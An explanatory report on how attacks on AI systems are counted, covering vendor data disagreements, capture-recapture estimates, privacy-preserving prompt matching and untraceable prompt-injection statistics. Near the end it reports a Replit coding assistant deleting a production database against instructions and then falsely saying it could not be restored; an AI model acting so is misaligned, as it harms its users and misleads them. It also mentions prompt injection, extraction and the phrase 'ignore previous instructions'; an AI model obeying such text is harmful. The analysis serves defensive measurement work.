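If OpenAI's score is 1 minus the attack success rate, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. That figure can't be fairly compared with either of Claude's, 31.5% and 0.5%, because known attacks are easier to resist than attackers who adapt. Even identical tests would measure only how well the models resist attacks, not how often anyone attacks them.

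Researchers in older branches of computer security have compared vendors' private records. Their results give some idea of how much AI vendors' data might differ.

### Ten datasets on flooding attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. Hiesgen and colleagues, whose team included staff from the security companies Netscout and Akamai, studied two kinds. In a direct-path attack, the attacker's machines send traffic straight to the target, often with forged return addresses. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers with the target's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the target.

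The comparison began with 24 reports by 22 vendors, most of them about 2022. Vendors generally reported more attacks, but F5 reported a 9.7% drop and Arelion a "dramatic" reduction. Five reports showed a rise in direct-path attacks and none showed a fall, while two showed a rise in reflection attacks and three showed a fall. Even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the vendor identified attacks, so readers couldn't tell whether attackers had treated the vendors' customers differently or the vendors had counted differently.

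The team then obtained ten datasets from seven sources, covering 2019 to mid-2023:

| Source | How it records attacks | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| UCSD and ORION, two network telescopes | They collect stray replies that reach unused internet addresses when attackers forge return addresses at random | Direct-path |
| Hopscotch and AmpPot, two sets of decoys | They pose as servers that attackers can misuse | Reflection |
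| Netscout | More than 500 internet providers and 1,500 companies send it statistics | Both |
| Akamai | It filters traffic that customers route through its network | Both |
| A European internet exchange | It counts attacks in traffic that customers asked it to discard | Both |

The team divided each week's count by the median of the same source's first 15 weeks so that the companies could keep their absolute counts private. Over the whole period, four of the five direct-path series rose, while Akamai's fell slightly. All five reflection series rose in 2020 and fell in 2021, then diverged. The team didn't adjust for growth in customers, which could explain a rise at Netscout. But the telescopes, which have no customers, also showed a rise, so direct-path attacks probably did become more common.

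The sources agreed much less on the size of the changes. In 2023 the exchange's weekly count of direct-path attacks reached about 30 times its starting level, while Akamai's peaks stayed below 1.3 times.

They also disagreed on timing. Hiesgen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the weekly counts. A rank correlation is 1 if two sources put the weeks in the same order from quietest to busiest, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For Netscout's direct-path series, the results were:

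| Series compared with Netscout's direct-path attacks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Netscout's own reflection attacks | 0.48 |
| Internet exchange, direct-path | 0.39 |
| UCSD telescope | 0.33 |
| ORION telescope | 0.20 |
| Akamai, direct-path | Not significant |

Even with a rank correlation of 0.39, one ranking accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other (0.39 squared). Netscout's direct-path counts correlated more strongly with its own reflection counts than with anyone else's direct-path counts. Attackers who combine the two types could produce this pattern, but so could anything peculiar to Netscout's customers or methods.

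After the team smoothed the series over 12 weeks, Akamai and the exchange had a correlation of −0.45, so one tended to record more direct-path attacks when the other recorded fewer. The team also calculated correlations for each quarter, and for most pairs of sources these ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Two sources can therefore trend in the same direction over four years and still move in opposite directions within a given quarter.

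### Why the sources disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in who the customers are. To use the Akamai service in the study, a customer must own a block of internet addresses that Akamai can reroute through its network, and many smaller organizations don't own one. The exchange counts an attack only if somebody asked it to discard the traffic, so its count also depends on customers' decisions.

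An observer's size and position also affect which attacks it records. The UCSD telescope covers about 12 million addresses and ORION about 500,000, so ORION misses smaller attacks. A decoy records a reflection attack only if the attacker chooses it as one of the servers to misuse. If a company stops a flood quickly, the target sends few stray replies, and another observer's telescope may record nothing.

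Definitions of an attack also differ. Hiesgen and colleagues cite earlier research in which using different definitions changed the set of targets that decoys recorded by 15% to 45%. Even within one dataset, the way attacks were grouped inflated the count. When attackers flooded many blocks of addresses in Brazil in mid-2022, the decoys' counts spiked because the software recorded an attack on one provider's many blocks as many attacks.

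Akamai's data probably described attacks on Akamai's customers well enough. But a reader who assumed the data represented the whole internet would have concluded that direct-path attacks were declining, even though four other sources recorded a rise.

### Matching a list without revealing private data

Weekly counts can't show whether two sources recorded the same attacks. Companies could settle this by exchanging lists of targets, but such lists would reveal which customers had come under attack. Hiesgen and colleagues found a way around the problem:

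1. They combined the records of the two telescopes and the two sets of decoys into one list of 28.5 million targets. Each entry was an internet address and a date, since addresses change owners.
2. They sent the list to Netscout and Akamai.
3. Each company looked for the same addresses and dates in its own records.
4. The companies returned the results of the matching and kept the underlying records to themselves.

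| | Netscout | Akamai |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the academic sources' targets that the company had also recorded | 2% to 6%, depending on the source | Under 0.25% |
| Share of the company's targets that at least one academic source had recorded | 23% | 33% |

The two rows differ because the lists have different lengths and scopes. Akamai compared only targets within its own network, so it could confirm hardly any of the 28.5 million. Its figure of under 0.25% is therefore not evidence of poor detection. The 33% is more informative because it shows that the four academic sources together missed two thirds of the attacks Akamai knew about.

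Netscout's percentages should also be read with caution, because its comparison used about 28% of its alerts and left out those below "medium" severity. As a result, it couldn't confirm many small attacks. It confirmed a larger share of prominent targets: 20% of the 155,663 that all four academic sources had recorded, which made up 0.55% of the list.

That 0.55% makes the academic sources seem to disagree more than they did, because telescopes and decoys record different types of attack. Sources of the same type overlapped much more. AmpPot shared 57% of its targets with Hopscotch, and the much larger UCSD telescope also recorded 87% of ORION's targets.

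With this method, outsiders must trust the company to do the matching properly, and nobody looks for attacks that no academic source recorded, because they aren't on the list. Still, unlike ordinary vendor reports, it gives outsiders a measure of how much each side misses, and it does so without exposing any customer.

### Two paid services that tracked the same attackers

Security companies also sell threat intelligence, which includes lists of internet addresses, website names and file fingerprints that attackers have used, known as indicators. High-end services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licenses forbid customers from sharing the data with researchers. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues got access to two leading services because one of them became an intern at an organization that subscribed to both. The team agreed not to name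 the vendors.

In five months of 2018, the two services had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13.0% of one vendor's list of about 340 and 1.3% of the other's of about 3,400.

The team also compared the two vendors' data on particular groups of attackers. Vendors invent their own names for these groups, so the same group may be Deep Panda to one vendor and APT19 to another. The team used a security researcher's published table of aliases to find 22 groups that both vendors tracked between 2013 and 2018. On average, only 2.5% of a group's file fingerprints, 2.8% of its internet addresses and 4.0% of its website names appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap was 21.0%, for one group's internet addresses. The team treated these indicators as valid for 360 days, where earlier researchers had used 30, which made matches more likely.

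When both vendors did list an indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. This average is based on only 44 indicators. It also leaves out indicators that only one vendor listed, so it can't show how long a vendor typically takes to catch up, if it does.

### Whether low overlap means poor coverage

The vendors may simply have had different customers. Suppose a group of attackers has 1,000 internet addresses and uses each one against only one victim. If each vendor protects a different tenth of the victims and catches every attack on them, each lists 100 addresses, and the lists have none in common. If the group instead uses every address against everyone, and each vendor catches a random tenth of the addresses, each again lists 100, but any two lists share about ten. The overlap is lower in the first case, even though those vendors catch every attack on their customers.

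Bouwman and colleagues partly answered this by comparing subscriptions on the same topic areas and looking at groups that both vendors claimed to track. A vendor that claims to track a group implies that it knows about more than the attacks on its own customers. But the team had access to only one customer's subscriptions, which covered three to five of the five to ten topic areas that each vendor offered. The overlap might differ in the others.

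Vendors may also leave indicators out deliberately. The team interviewed 14 professionals who used paid services and found that they worried more about analysts' time than about missed attacks. They preferred short, selective lists with few false alarms. Two vendors with similar records could therefore publish very different lists.

These explanations matter much more to a customer judging a vendor's quality than to someone deciding whether one vendor's data can stand for the field. Whatever the cause, a reader with only one of the two lists from 2018 would have lacked at least 87% of the other vendor's indicators.

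A company could separate the explanations by running both vendors' products on the same traffic. The customer would be the same, so any difference in the results would have to come from detection or selection.

### Estimating what both vendors missed

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of how many cases appear on neither. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture, and the rough totals given earlier for web hosts and résumés come from it.

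Suppose vendor A lists 2,000 attack campaigns, vendor B lists 1,500, and 300 campaigns appear on both lists (all invented). Vendor A found 300 of B's 1,500 campaigns, or 20%. If the lists are independent, meaning that a campaign on B's list is no more and no less likely than any other to be on A's, then A also found 20% of all campaigns. Since A found 2,000, the total must be 10,000. As a formula:

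total = (A's list × B's list) / overlap = (2,000 × 1,500) / 300 = 10,000

The two lists together contain 3,200 different campaigns, so neither vendor found the other 6,800. By the same reasoning, the larger of Bouwman's two services found 13.0% of all the indicators in its topic areas, and the smaller one found 1.3%.

But vendors' lists are rarely independent. Here are two invented fields in which the vendors would publish exactly the same three numbers:

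| Invented field | All campaigns | On A's list | On B's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious wording | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Subtle wording | 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| **Total, if wording matters** | **31,000** | **2,000** | **1,500** | **300** |
| Attacks on banks | 3,200 | 1,600 | 300 | 150 |
| Attacks on shops | 3,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 150 |
| **Total, if customers matter** | **6,400** | **2,000** | **1,500** | **300** |

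When detection depends on how a campaign is worded, both vendors catch half of the obvious campaigns and very few of the subtle ones. Most of the campaigns on both lists are therefore obvious ones, which makes the lists look more complete than they are, and the formula estimates less than a third of the true total. When detection depends on which customers a vendor protects, A mostly covers banks and B mostly covers shops. Their lists then overlap less than independent lists of the same length would, and the formula estimates 10,000 campaigns when there are only 6,400.

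Nobody could tell from the three published numbers whether the total was 6,400, 10,000 or 31,000. If the vendors published separate counts for obvious and subtle campaigns, the formula would give the right total for each, 1,000 obvious campaigns (500 × 500 / 250) and 30,000 subtle ones (1,500 × 1,000 / 50). Like reweighting one vendor's data, this works only if someone knows which groups to separate.

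Other mistakes can be just as large. If 500 entries on each list are false alarms, the lists contain only 1,500 and 1,000 real campaigns, and the true total is 5,000, half the estimate. If vendors copy entries from each other's public reports, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low.

Hiesgen's decoys show how badly the method can go wrong with real data. Hopscotch and AmpPot each recorded about 48% of the 28.5 million targets on the academic list. Their overlap was 57%, so the formula gives a total of about 24 million reflection targets, and the two decoys together would have recorded about 82% of them.

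Netscout's records suggest that the decoys' coverage was much lower. All four academic sources together had recorded only 23% of the Netscout targets in the comparison. If about half of the Netscout targets were hit by reflection attacks, which is roughly the usual share in Netscout's data, the decoys had recorded at most 46% of that half. Matching problems may explain some of the gap, because Netscout's data were anonymized. But the two sets of decoys probably also miss many of the same attacks, since neither can record an attacker who recognizes and avoids decoys.

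### What carries over to attacks on AI

The warning about short trends applies to Check Point's fivefold rise, which covers March to May 2026 and comes from one vendor. In the data on flooding attacks, vendors often contradicted each other over a single quarter. AI security companies could also copy the solution to the privacy problem by publishing weekly detections relative to a starting level. Several such series would show whether other vendors also recorded a rise that spring, although customer growth could still raise all of them.

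A shared target list would work for injections planted on web pages, because each page has an address. Khodayari and colleagues used three sources, which had at most 98 of 2,042 affected hosts in common. They could send their 11,722 page addresses to companies that run browser agents, and each company could report how many of those pages its agents had opened and how many its detector had flagged. The list would need dates, as Hiesgen's did, because owners edit and remove pages.

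Model developers could also compare records, because accounts used for model extraction leave internet addresses and payment details. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have been exchanging information about extraction attempts through the Frontier Model Forum since early 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that they aren't sure how much antitrust law allows them to share. The companies don't appear to have published how many campaigns more than one of them found.

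If AI developers exchanged data on attackers, the exchange itself would complicate a capture–recapture estimate. If Anthropic warned Google about a network of accounts, Google would be more likely to find that network, which would increase the overlap between their data and lower the estimated total. The developers would have to count only what each had detected before any warning. Attackers' habits could also lower the estimate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some attackers use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. If large operations do this more than small ones, the overlap will consist mostly of large operations, and the estimate will miss many small ones.

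Chatbot prompts are much harder to match. An attacker can reword or translate a prompt without changing its purpose, so two vendors' records of the same attack may have no words in common. Thousands of unrelated people may also type "ignore previous instructions", so identical text doesn't show that the same person attacked both vendors' customers.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a partial substitute for a stable identifier. They work at Microsoft and designed it for separate AI services within one company, which privacy rules may prevent from sharing users' prompts. When a service flags a prompt, the software turns it into a fingerprint:

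1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It converts the text into a long series of numbers that represents its meaning. Rewordings of the same request get similar numbers.
3. It reduces each number to a single bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not.
4. It flips some of the bits at random, to make it harder for anyone to reconstruct the prompt.

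The other services make fingerprints of their own prompts in the same way and look for close matches. The chance that a bit stays as it was is

e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α is a privacy setting, and a smaller α means more flipping. With α = 2, about 88% of bits stay the same. If two services make fingerprints of the same prompt, a given bit agrees when both keep it or both flip it, which happens with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. Unrelated prompts would agree on about half of their bits if the bits were like coin tosses. With 1,000 bits, chance alone would almost never raise that to 79%, so services can recognize the same prompt despite the noise.

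In tests, BinaryShield scored 0.94 on a measure that combines missed matches and false matches, where 1 is perfect. An older way of comparing texts without sharing them scored 0.77. In a larger simulation of a company's traffic, BinaryShield matched 79.2% of attacks correctly. That is useful for warning other services, but a capture–recapture estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If vendors A and B failed to recognize half of their 300 shared campaigns, the estimated total would double from 10,000 to 20,000. Competing companies would also have to agree on the same model and settings for their fingerprints to be comparable.

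Two companies can match their records exactly when both handle the same message. For example, a filter vendor and a model developer may both log a prompt to a bank's chatbot, with the same text at nearly the same time. They could compare scrambled versions of the text and count how many attacks each had flagged. This would test their detectors on the same traffic, but would leave out any attack the filter blocked before it reached the model.

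Vendors could also compare categories of attack instead of individual prompts, but they would need a common way of sorting them. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, suggests labelling an attack by the attacker's aim, such as the tool targeted and the intended effect, because the wording varies too much. The categories in existing schemes don't match well. When *SoK* (2026) mapped older schemes onto a new one, one older category, "prompt engineering", could correspond to any of five new ones. The new scheme sorts attacks by technique and leaves out goals such as obtaining the system prompt, so two vendors that adopted it still couldn't check Lakera's 60% figure.

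Even when two vendors use the same categories, they may classify the same text differently and both be right. Chang and colleagues point out that the same words may be an attack or an ordinary request, depending on what the user wants and what the system's rules allow. For example, asking a bank's chatbot to print its system prompt is an attack if a stranger does it but routine testing if the developer does. Security companies have a milder version of this problem with flooding attacks, which can resemble a sudden rush of real visitors. To compare AI attacks, vendors would have to record the text of each prompt, who sent it, and what the application allowed.

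## What readers are not shown, and how figures change when repeated

Readers can't adjust a vendor's figures to account for its customers, detector or counting unit if the vendor keeps those details private. Companies gate reports, meaning they limit who may read them or the data behind them. They put full reports behind forms, leave out methods, publish only selected results, or show the details only to partners and regulators. Missing details also make it harder to notice when someone repeats a figure incorrectly.

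### How each kind of gating affects what a reader can conclude

Many companies publish their headline findings but ask for contact details before sharing the full report. The public page for AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* reports a 340% increase in prompt injection attacks, based on more than 10,000 AI security incidents. The methodology is in the last of the downloadable report's seven chapters. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people see such a page and 500 download the report, the other 95% have the figure without the method, and some of them may cite it in articles.

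The pages readers can see without signing up can leave out caveats. Lakera's download page, for example, displays its figure of nearly 60% without mentioning the hacking game. The sign-up form itself doesn't make the data less accurate, and a careful reader can complete it in a minute.

Filling in a form to get the full report doesn't help if that report also leaves out the method. Google published its full account of web injections free online and explained how it searched, but it gave no counts. How much an omission matters depends on the claim. Readers can't calculate a rate without a denominator, and a trend is hard to interpret without the dates of detector changes. Neither omission weakens a claim that an attack exists, and Google supported that claim by printing several of the injections it found.

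Selective publication is harder to notice, because every published number can be correct. A vendor might track 20 types of attack, each with about 100 detections a quarter, and announce whichever type grew most. Even if the counts change only by chance, the announced type will typically show a rise of about 30%, and a different type will probably grow most next quarter. A vendor can also choose its dates. If a detection rate varies between 0.2% and 1%, a chart that starts in the lowest month and ends in the highest will show a fivefold rise.

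Google published a trend only for the malicious category, not for pranks or search engine optimization. That isn't very suspicious, since most people would have picked that category before seeing any data. Vendors can remove the doubt by reporting the same categories, including the less interesting ones, on the same dates every year.

When a company shares details confidentially, someone outside it sees what readers do not. The organizers of Gray Swan's contest gave their full data to government AI institutes, and Anthropic sent technical evidence of extraction to the authorities. Sharing with a few recipients is better than sharing with nobody because they may catch a mistake, but it helps the public only if they report what they checked. If a regulator repeats a company's total without explaining where it came from, the figure looks to readers like a second source.

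### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this data. Prompts contain customers' private information, and even a count can identify a customer. For example, a vendor that protects only two hospitals comes close to naming them if it reports a surge of attacks on hospitals.

Publishing attacks can also help attackers. Attacks that had already worked in Gray Swan's contest succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro five times as often as contest attempts in general. A vendor that published its most successful attacks would give attackers a similar collection.

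Information about a detector's weak points is also sensitive. If a company published a table showing that its filter catches 95% of attacks with stock phrases and 40% of the rest, attackers would learn to avoid those phrases. Secrecy gives less protection than it seems to, at least for filters that anyone can try. Lakera's free account allowed 10,000 requests a month, plenty to find out by trial and error what gets through.

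These are reasons to withhold prompts, customers' names and detection rates for each type of attack, but not the number of customers or the total number of prompts. Vendors may prefer to hide those totals from competitors, but they can publish a ratio instead. If attacks rose by 340%, there were 4.4 times as many as before. If the vendor also had three times as many customers, attacks per customer rose by only 47% (4.4 / 3 = 1.47). Readers could work this out without knowing the number of customers.

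A report with the following facts would let readers make most of the corrections that matter:

| Fact to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Which products and kinds of customer the data cover, and whether they include tests or games | Judge which systems the figures describe |
| Number of customers in each period, or the ratio | Separate growth in business from growth in attacks |
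| Total prompts or pages screened | Turn a count into a rate |
| Counting unit, and the largest source's share of the count | See whether one customer or attacker dominates |
| Changes to the detector or the categories, and their effect on older data | Separate better detection from more attacks |
| Share of a random sample of flags that people confirmed | Allow for false alarms |
| Why the report covers these dates | Allow for selection |
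| For a borrowed figure, the document that first published it | Check the original |

All of this fits in a paragraph. An invented vendor could write:

> From April to June we screened 410 million prompts for 320 customers, up from 350 million for 300 in the previous quarter. We flagged 820,000 prompts, up from 630,000. In both quarters, staff confirmed 90% of a random sample of 500 flags. No customer accounts for more than 8% of flags. We updated the detector on April 1, and the new version flags 8% more of the previous quarter's prompts than the old one.

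The number of flags rose by 30%, but the share of prompts flagged rose by 11%, from 0.18% to 0.20%. After adjusting for the new detector, the share rose by about 3%. The paragraph doesn't include prompts or customers' names, or indicate which attacks the detector misses.

### A 340% rise with no traceable source

The same 340% figure appears in many articles on prompt injection in 2026, which credit it to different organizations. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, credits the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit known for its security standards. Kelly calls a rise of about 340% in documented attempts the "headline finding" of the Center's April 1, 2026 report, and cites the Center's web page for the report, a press release, and a news article as sources for the findings.

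None of the three sources contains the figure. The page for the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), dated March 18, describes prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to US state and local governments. Its account of what attackers are doing is based on "open-source reporting", meaning published material rather than the Center's own telemetry. The Center's press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), is dated April 1 and has no attack counts. The news article, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, mainly describes demonstrations by researchers. Its only percentages come from a survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs about their use of AI.

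A press office is unlikely to leave out a headline finding. Even if Kelly is right about the report, the Center didn't measure the rise itself, because Kelly says the report drew on "industry threat intelligence" from late 2025. Kelly doesn't name the company that supplied this intelligence or give the number of attempts in either year.

Other writers credit other sources for the 340% figure. UD (2026), a Hong Kong technology company, attributes it to OWASP's 2026 data. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* cites an "OWASP 2026 LLM Security Report". Smart Toolbox AI (2026), a blog, cites a threat summary from Express Computer. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes the figure to OrcaRouter's own report.

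| Who gives the figure | What rose by 340% | When | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Documented attempts | Year to late 2025 | Center for Internet Security |
| UD | Attacks | "In 2026" | OWASP |
| AI Magicx | Attacks | Year over year | OWASP |
| Smart Toolbox AI | Documented attempts against enterprise productivity platforms | March–April 2026, compared with a year earlier | Express Computer |
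| ThreatCluster | Attacks | Year over year | OrcaRouter |
| AstraBastion | Attacks | Not stated on the public page | Its own analysis |

AI Magicx's account of OWASP is unreliable in other ways. It prints ten risks that it calls OWASP's 2026 list and says were updated early that year, but the entries are essentially those of the 2023 list. OWASP released its actual 2026 list in August, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

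Copying is a much simpler explanation than coincidence for why the same 340% figure appears under several organizations' names, for different attacks and different periods. This holds even though a search for "340%" finds only the pages that agree, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. One of these companies may have made a real measurement that others then borrowed and credited to better-known organizations. In that case, the 340% would be one vendor's figure, subject to the usual questions about its customers and detector.

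A rise of 340% is plausible. Google's 32% increase took three months, and four such increases would multiply the number of malicious web injections by about three (1.32⁴ = 3.04), a rise of about 200% in a year. But this doesn't show that anyone measured the 340%. Until someone produces the counts for both years, the figure shouldn't be used as evidence of a trend, and the six accounts shouldn't be treated as six observations.

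### Other figures that changed source or meaning

Another popular statistic has two supposed sources. Elad (2026), in *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026*, writes that Cisco found prompt injection weaknesses in 73% of audited AI deployments. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* credits OWASP with a figure of "over 73%". Two sentences later, it cites Cisco for the share of organizations that plan to use AI agents. With the two names so close together, a writer summarizing a page like this could easily credit the wrong one, but this doesn't show which attribution is right.

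The meaning also changed. Elad wrote about weaknesses, while UD wrote that prompt injection *attacks* appear in 73% of audited deployments. An auditor can find a weakness in a system that nobody has attacked. Companies that pay for an audit may also not be typical, so even the original figure might not describe all deployments.

The source given for a figure can change within a single article. Kelly cites a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers as finding that 34.7% of organizations had bought or built dedicated defenses. Later, Kelly reverses the figure to say that about two thirds of AI deployments, rather than organizations, lack such defenses, and attributes this to the Center for Internet Security. UD gives the 34.7% directly after its OWASP figures without mentioning VentureBeat, so readers don't learn that it came from about 100 people. For a random sample of that size,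 the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

Figures like these become a problem when they seem to supply missing data. Estimating the overall share of attacks that seek a system prompt, for example, requires the ratio of direct to indirect attacks. Elad puts indirect attacks at over 55% of the total, and Kelly, again crediting the Center, at more than 80%. If Lakera's 60% held for direct attacks and the share among indirect ones were close to zero, as in Khodayari and colleagues' web scan, the overall share would be about 27% with Elad's ratio and 12% with Kelly's. Neither writer explains how the two types were counted, so both estimates are no better than guesses.

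The 540% rise in Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, is much easier to trace. HackerOne runs programs that pay independent researchers for reporting security flaws, and its annual report draws on 99 customers, more than 1,820 researchers and 580,000 vulnerabilities. The rise is in prompt injection vulnerabilities that researchers found, but Witts introduces it by saying that "attacks targeting production AI are surging". The number of flaws reported doesn't measure attacks, because criminals might exploit one flaw thousands of times or never. It can also rise because more customers invite researchers to test their AI systems.

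### Attempts that became successes

Unit 42's evidence was a scam page with hidden instructions meant to fool an ad-checking system. It knew of no confirmed case in which such instructions had fooled a real one. UD describes the finding as "ad review evasion on live commercial platforms", and Elad calls it a "real-world AI ad review bypass attack". Elad's phrase can mean an attempt to get past the reviewer, but many readers will take it to mean the attempt worked.

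UD adds that Unit 42 documented system prompt extraction from enterprise chatbots. Unit 42 lists system prompt leakage among the aims of instructions it found on web pages, so UD reports an aim as a result and misstates where Unit 42 found it. Kelly writes that AI agents are "routinely encountering" injected instructions, but Unit 42 measured what was on the pages in its telemetry, not how often agents visit them.

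Press coverage of Google's web scan shows the same change. AI News (2026) opened by reporting that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google had searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and found mostly pranks and experiments. It hadn't observed any agents. AI News correctly named the archive, but illustrated the danger with an imagined recruiter whose agent leaks a staff directory. A hurried reader could mistake this example for one of Google's findings.

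SecurityWeek covered the same scan and kept Google's qualification that attackers had not yet used advanced research techniques on a large scale. The warnings in the two stories are similar, but only SecurityWeek's readers learn how weak the attacks were.

Smaller changes can mislead readers just as much. Help Net Security's summary of Google's categories listed search engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away under malicious intent. Google counted only data theft and destruction as malicious, and its 32% increase applies only to those. Anyone who combines that list with Google's figure will conclude that a much broader set of injections grew by 32%.

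Help Net Security also described Google's source as "a repository of 2–3 billion crawled pages per month", and named Common Crawl only later, inside a quotation. A note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites that article and says Google crawled the pages itself. This makes Google's scan appear independent of Khodayari and colleagues', but both teams searched Common Crawl. It also suggests that Google used the much larger collection behind its search engine. Both scans miss pages that Common Crawl doesn't reach, so neither can be used to check the other for that gap.

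Google's February report on threats to Gemini could lead to a similar mistake about attackers. It attributes extraction to private companies and researchers, and describes government-backed groups that use Gemini for other purposes. A story that blames foreign governments for the extraction merges these two findings and misleads readers about who wants to copy models.

### Who receives reports of attacks

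Some organizations collect attack reports that the public never sees. Of these, the Frontier Model Forum, through which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic exchange information about extraction, comes closest to covering ordinary attempts. But the Forum doesn't give outsiders a count of attempts, and companies that sell filters or build chatbots on other firms' models aren't part of the exchange.

Many industries have centers for sharing warnings about attacks. The Center for Internet Security runs one for US state and local governments, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members could report attempted prompt injection as well as successful attacks. But membership has carried a fee since June 2025, so members may be the governments with more money for security. Towns that can't afford the fee may also be the least able to detect an attack, so figures based on members' reports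 could miss the places with the weakest defenses.

Governments also require reports of serious incidents, but not of everyday attempts. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) lists several deadlines. New York's RAISE Act gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report an incident, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Two broader EU security laws set shorter deadlines. DORA, which covers the financial sector, requires notice of major incidents within four hours, and NIS2, which covers essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours.

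| Arrangement | Does it cover ordinary attempts? | Who can read the reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, for extraction | Participating developers |
| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Possibly, if members report them | Paying members, for the center's services |
| SB 53 | No | California officials; the public gets an anonymized summary |
| EU AI Act | No | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |

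California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it leads to injury or death. Extraction through a model's API doesn't take the weights, so even a campaign of millions of queries wouldn't normally have to be reported. Outsiders can't get the reports through California's public records law, but the office has to publish anonymized summaries each year, starting in 2027.

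The EU AI Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report them to the AI Office. The Act requires the authorities and the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

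These thresholds make sense for regulators, who couldn't investigate every hostile message typed into a chatbot. But they also mean that the reports can't supply the missing denominator, the total number of attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies face a million injection attempts in one year, of which 1,000 get past their defenses and one causes enough harm to be reportable. The next year there are ten million attempts, but better defenses again let only 1,000 through. The regulator may receive one report each year, even though attempts have risen tenfold.

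Incident reports also include events that aren't attacks. In 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing, then wrongly claimed that the database couldn't be restored. Help Net Security notes that there was no attacker. A register of harmful AI incidents should include that case, but anyone using the register to count attacks would have to exclude it.

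OWASP's comparison of expert opinion with incident data shows which problems incident records capture well. According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners' concern about leaks of sensitive information closely matched the number of real incidents, but their concern about prompt injection did not. A leak is often discovered when someone finds data where it shouldn't be, even if no one attacked the system, whereas a blocked injection leaves no evidence outside the company.
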